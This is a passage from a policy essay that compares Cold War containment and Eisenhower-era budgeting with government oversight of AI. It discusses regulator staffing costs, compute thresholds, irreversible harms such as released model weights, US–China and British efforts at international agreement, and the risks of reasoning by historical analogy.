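Project Solarium has had few imitators. Smith, Clayton and Bray (2025), in *Project Solarium*, mention a 2019 cybersecurity exercise and very limited use by British ministries. They want Britain to revive the method for problems such as public health and migration. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on exercises in which players face an imagined AI crisis with a simulated national security adviser. In Solarium, by contrast, each team had to defend one long-term strategy and estimate its cost. A government could do the same for AI by having one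 team design a full-size regulator and another a narrow one.

In an interview for a Yale student magazine, Gaddis likened AI to steam power, electricity and aviation, and did not apply containment to it (Adamantidi, 2026, *AI and the Historian*). The comparison between containment and AI oversight is therefore untested, and it holds better on some points than on others.

### One opponent or many

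Containment was directed at one main opponent. In his Hoover Institution essay, Gaddis doubts that the strategy suits a world in which the dangers are "multiple, murky, and potential". AI oversight faces dangers of that kind, because it has to deal with several developers, their customers, criminals, foreign governments and a technology that its makers do not fully understand.

Supervising AI developers is still easier than containing the Soviet Union was. Moscow could answer American rearmament with its own, and Hanoi could send more soldiers south. An American AI company has to obey the courts. If a regulator hires 100 more evaluators, the company may hire more lawyers, but it has no reason to build more dangerous models. The regulator also doesn't need to match the company's spending. The Internal Revenue Service can audit companies far richer than itself because the law obliges them to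 open their books. This favors raising means, because AI companies would offset less of the increase than Moscow or Hanoi could.

The argument does not extend to criminals or foreign laboratories. An American regulator could not inspect them however large its budget, so reducing the danger from them depends on better defenses or agreements with other governments.

Containment was also meant to end once Soviet leaders changed their conduct. AI oversight has no similar end point, so Eisenhower's question about what a country can afford every year applies to it. Oversight is easier to afford than containment was in 1953, because a full-size regulator's staff, at the size estimated earlier, would cost between $75 million and $300 million a year.

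### Who makes the promises and who pays

Eisenhower could make his advisers consider policy and cost in the same meeting, though Congress still had to approve the spending. Nobody has that much control over AI oversight. States have passed laws, companies have made and withdrawn promises, and Congress has not settled what the federal government should do. Smith and colleagues ask whether Solarium would need changes in a system where the executive has less control, and AI oversight is such a system.

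The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities". According to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026), the framework also asks Congress to limit the states' power to regulate AI. The White House therefore needed Congress both to increase federal means and to reduce the states' commitments.

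Divided control makes commitments hard to trim. If Congress decided that some danger did not warrant a federal inspector, New York could still require reports about it unless Congress overrode the state's law. The White House framework leans toward overriding state laws, but the three proposals from members of Congress would leave stronger ones in place. Adding means is simpler, because Congress can pay for a federal testing body whose results the states are free to use, so this difference too favors raising means. But divided control also makes it easy to promise too much. A state legislature can create a duty without asking whether enough auditors exist, much as Truman could announce a doctrine without first asking Congress for army divisions.

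### Ranking the dangers

Kennan could rank regions because steelworks and coal mines are easy to see and slow to move. Computing power gives AI regulators a similar measure. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 study Hatz reviews, argue that advanced chips are a good point of control because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. But they note that chips are harder to detect than uranium, and that a developer can release a trained model's weights, the files that let other people run it. Once the weights are released, monitoring the original data center is much less useful.

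The dangers are harder to rank than the developers. After Hiroshima, every government knew what an atomic bomb could do, but several studies in Hatz's review find no comparable agreement about AI. Officials ranking biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control have no measure like steel production to compare them by.

A regulator with little money therefore has better reason to supervise fewer developers than to ignore whole classes of danger. Much as in strongpoint defense, it could concentrate on the few companies with the most computing power and still test their models for many kinds of harm.

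### Korea and the overlooked developer

Strongpoint defense went wrong in Korea. The last American combat troops left in June 1949, and in January 1950 Acheson publicly described a Pacific defense line that excluded the country. When North Korea invaded in June, Truman sent troops within days. The first American ground unit to fight, about 540 men from the occupation army in Japan, met the North Koreans on July 5 and lost. The United States could reverse its policy quickly because it had forces nearby, but those forces were not ready to fight.

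Something milder has already happened in AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled the best publicly available American ones on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built it on an earlier model with 37 billion parameters active at a time, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training that earlier model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 at which New York's law and the July text of the FRONTIER Act begin to apply. R1 caused no catastrophe, but it shows that a developer well below the threshold can suddenly matter.

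The best answer is to narrow the list and keep a reserve of evaluators who are not assigned to any company. Twenty of them would cost $10 million a year at the earlier figure of $500,000 each. They would also need a legal right to examine a newly important developer. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would not give them that right, because only Congress could lower the Act's thresholds.

### Mistakes that cannot be reversed

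Some Cold War losses were recoverable. The United States "lost" China in 1949 but was working with it against Moscow by the 1970s. A nuclear war could not have been reversed. AI dangers also differ in whether they can be reversed. A regulator can suspend a model that runs on its developer's servers and lift the suspension if it was wrong, but it can't retrieve published weights from everyone who has copied them. Nuclear history offers no direct parallel to that risk, according to Hatz's review.

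A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether a government can stop a harm after it begins. Suppose a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real and, if real, would do 10 units of harm a year. Supervising it for 20 years would prevent the harm and cost 10 units in total. If the government ignores the danger but can stop the harm after two years, its expected loss is 10 percent of 20 units, or 2, plus about 1 for the supervision it would then need. That total of about 3 is less than the cost of supervising from the start. If the government can never stop the harm, its expected loss over the 20 years is 10 percent of 200 units, or 20, which is twice the cost of supervision.

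So irreversible dangers favor paying for inspections before release, while fines and liability may be enough for mistakes a government can correct. But this result depends heavily on the 10 percent probability. Below 5 percent, ignoring even the irreversible danger would be cheaper in this example, and nobody can yet estimate such probabilities for AI with much confidence.

### Budgets and the speed of change

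NSC-68's drafters expected the Soviet stockpile to grow from between 10 and 20 bombs to 200 in four years. Starting from 15, the stockpile would double about every 13 months. Epoch AI (2024) estimated in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* that the computation used to train leading models had doubled every five or six months since 2010. Federal agencies usually begin planning a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year starts. Over 18 months, the Soviet stockpile would have grown by a factor of about 2.6, and training computation by a factor of 8 to 11.

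Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since developers' safeguards may also improve. But a budget based on the threat at the time of planning would probably be out of date before the money arrived. That is a problem for NSC-68's rule that means should match the threat, and for any list of dangers that Congress writes into law.

General-purpose means stay useful longest as AI changes. With some help from biologists, a skilled evaluator can switch from testing for cyberattack risks to testing for biological weapons risks far sooner than Congress can amend a statute. A levy on developers' spending would grow with the industry without a new vote each year. The speed of change therefore favors raising means, provided that Congress lets the regulator decide where to use them.

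### Agreement with rivals

A government can also try to reduce the danger by agreement, as Nixon did with China. So far, the great powers have said more about AI than they have put in writing. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

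An earlier summit had a more practical result. In September the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could help if a training run failed and one government suspected the other of sabotage.

Governments can keep promises that were never written down. Kennedy gave the Soviet Union only a spoken assurance that he would remove the American missiles from Turkey, and they were gone within six months. But Moscow could see whether the missiles had left. A promise between Washington and Beijing to have officers choose targets would be harder to check, because neither government can easily see whether an officer or a computer program on the other side made the choice.

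*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. So far it is a British proposal that no other government has accepted. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. If the talks stall, Britain could end up with neither the principles nor the bill.

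Verification is likely to be the hardest part. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings from arms control with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev offered three. They never agreed on the number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. Negotiators of AI agreements could also begin with what they can check. Baker, another author in Hatz's review, thinks verification might be manageable if it concentrates on chips.

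Rivals also have to think the terms are fair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They contrast the plan with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting such weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at whether the United States could reduce rivals' fears through its own restraint, which need not wait for a treaty.

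Even a good AI treaty might not save a regulator much money. An arms treaty could let the United States build fewer missiles, but under an AI treaty it would still have to supervise the same companies, and would also have to prove to China that they were complying. If treaty inspections required 30 more people, the staff of 150 estimated earlier would grow to 180. The larger benefit would be political. Companies and governments often refuse to slow down because a rival would carry on, and a treaty that both sides could verify would weaken that excuse.

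### How historical comparisons mislead

In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong found that US officials making the Vietnam decisions of 1965 used historical comparisons to decide what kind of problem they faced, what was at stake and which response would work. The Korean War had an especially strong influence. It led officials to think that the United States was facing outside aggression and could defeat it, but also that too large an attack on North Vietnam might bring in China. George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that South Vietnam had a much weaker government than South Korea and faced an insurgency, not a conventional invasion. He thought the French defeat in Indochina was a better guide. Khong concluded that policymakers tend to choose comparisons for their surface resemblance and keep them even when contrary evidence appears.

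In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised officials to separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume before relying on a precedent, then list how the precedent resembles the present and how it differs. One of their cases is the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died at Fort Dix, New Jersey, officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the program after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis.

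In AI oversight, the regulator's budget and the number of leading developers are known, but the chance of a catastrophe is unclear. Many people assume that a rival would exploit any pause, and calling AI development a "race" makes that assumption easy to mistake for a fact.

Scholars disagree about how useful nuclear history is for AI oversight. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear weapons policy "provides a satisfactory template for AI arms control". Hatz argues more modestly that a comparison can be useful because it shows which policies would fail under different conditions. Her position is safer because private companies lead AI development and software is much harder to count than missiles. Aviation and nuclear power are probably closer precedents than containment for domestic oversight, because their regulators also inspect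 companies that want to stay in business.

Trachtenberg doubts that the famous strategy papers of the early Cold War are good models. He argues that a grand strategy has to be simple and cover everything, so its writers look for an equally sweeping theory and lose sight of the actual dispute. Kennan's "X" article called for counterforce "at every point" where the Russians encroached, and Trachtenberg thinks an oversimplified idea of containment later caused much trouble, above all in Vietnam. The most dangerous issue was Germany, which the Soviet foreign minister was still calling "problem number one" in 1963. Trachtenberg would rather officials studied what past governments could have done better in particular cases and built up a few general principles from them. Officials overseeing AI might begin with an incident that a developer reported late or an audit that missed a fault.

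Gaddis thinks more highly of grand strategy, but he gives a similar warning in his Hoover essay. He writes that principles may transfer to another time but copied strategies do not, because "Copying substitutes for thinking by ignoring context altogether." One principle AI regulators can use is to compare a promise with the means to keep it before making it. It would be copying to treat every AI danger as vital because NSC-68 treated every region that way, or to rely on enormous fines because Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons.
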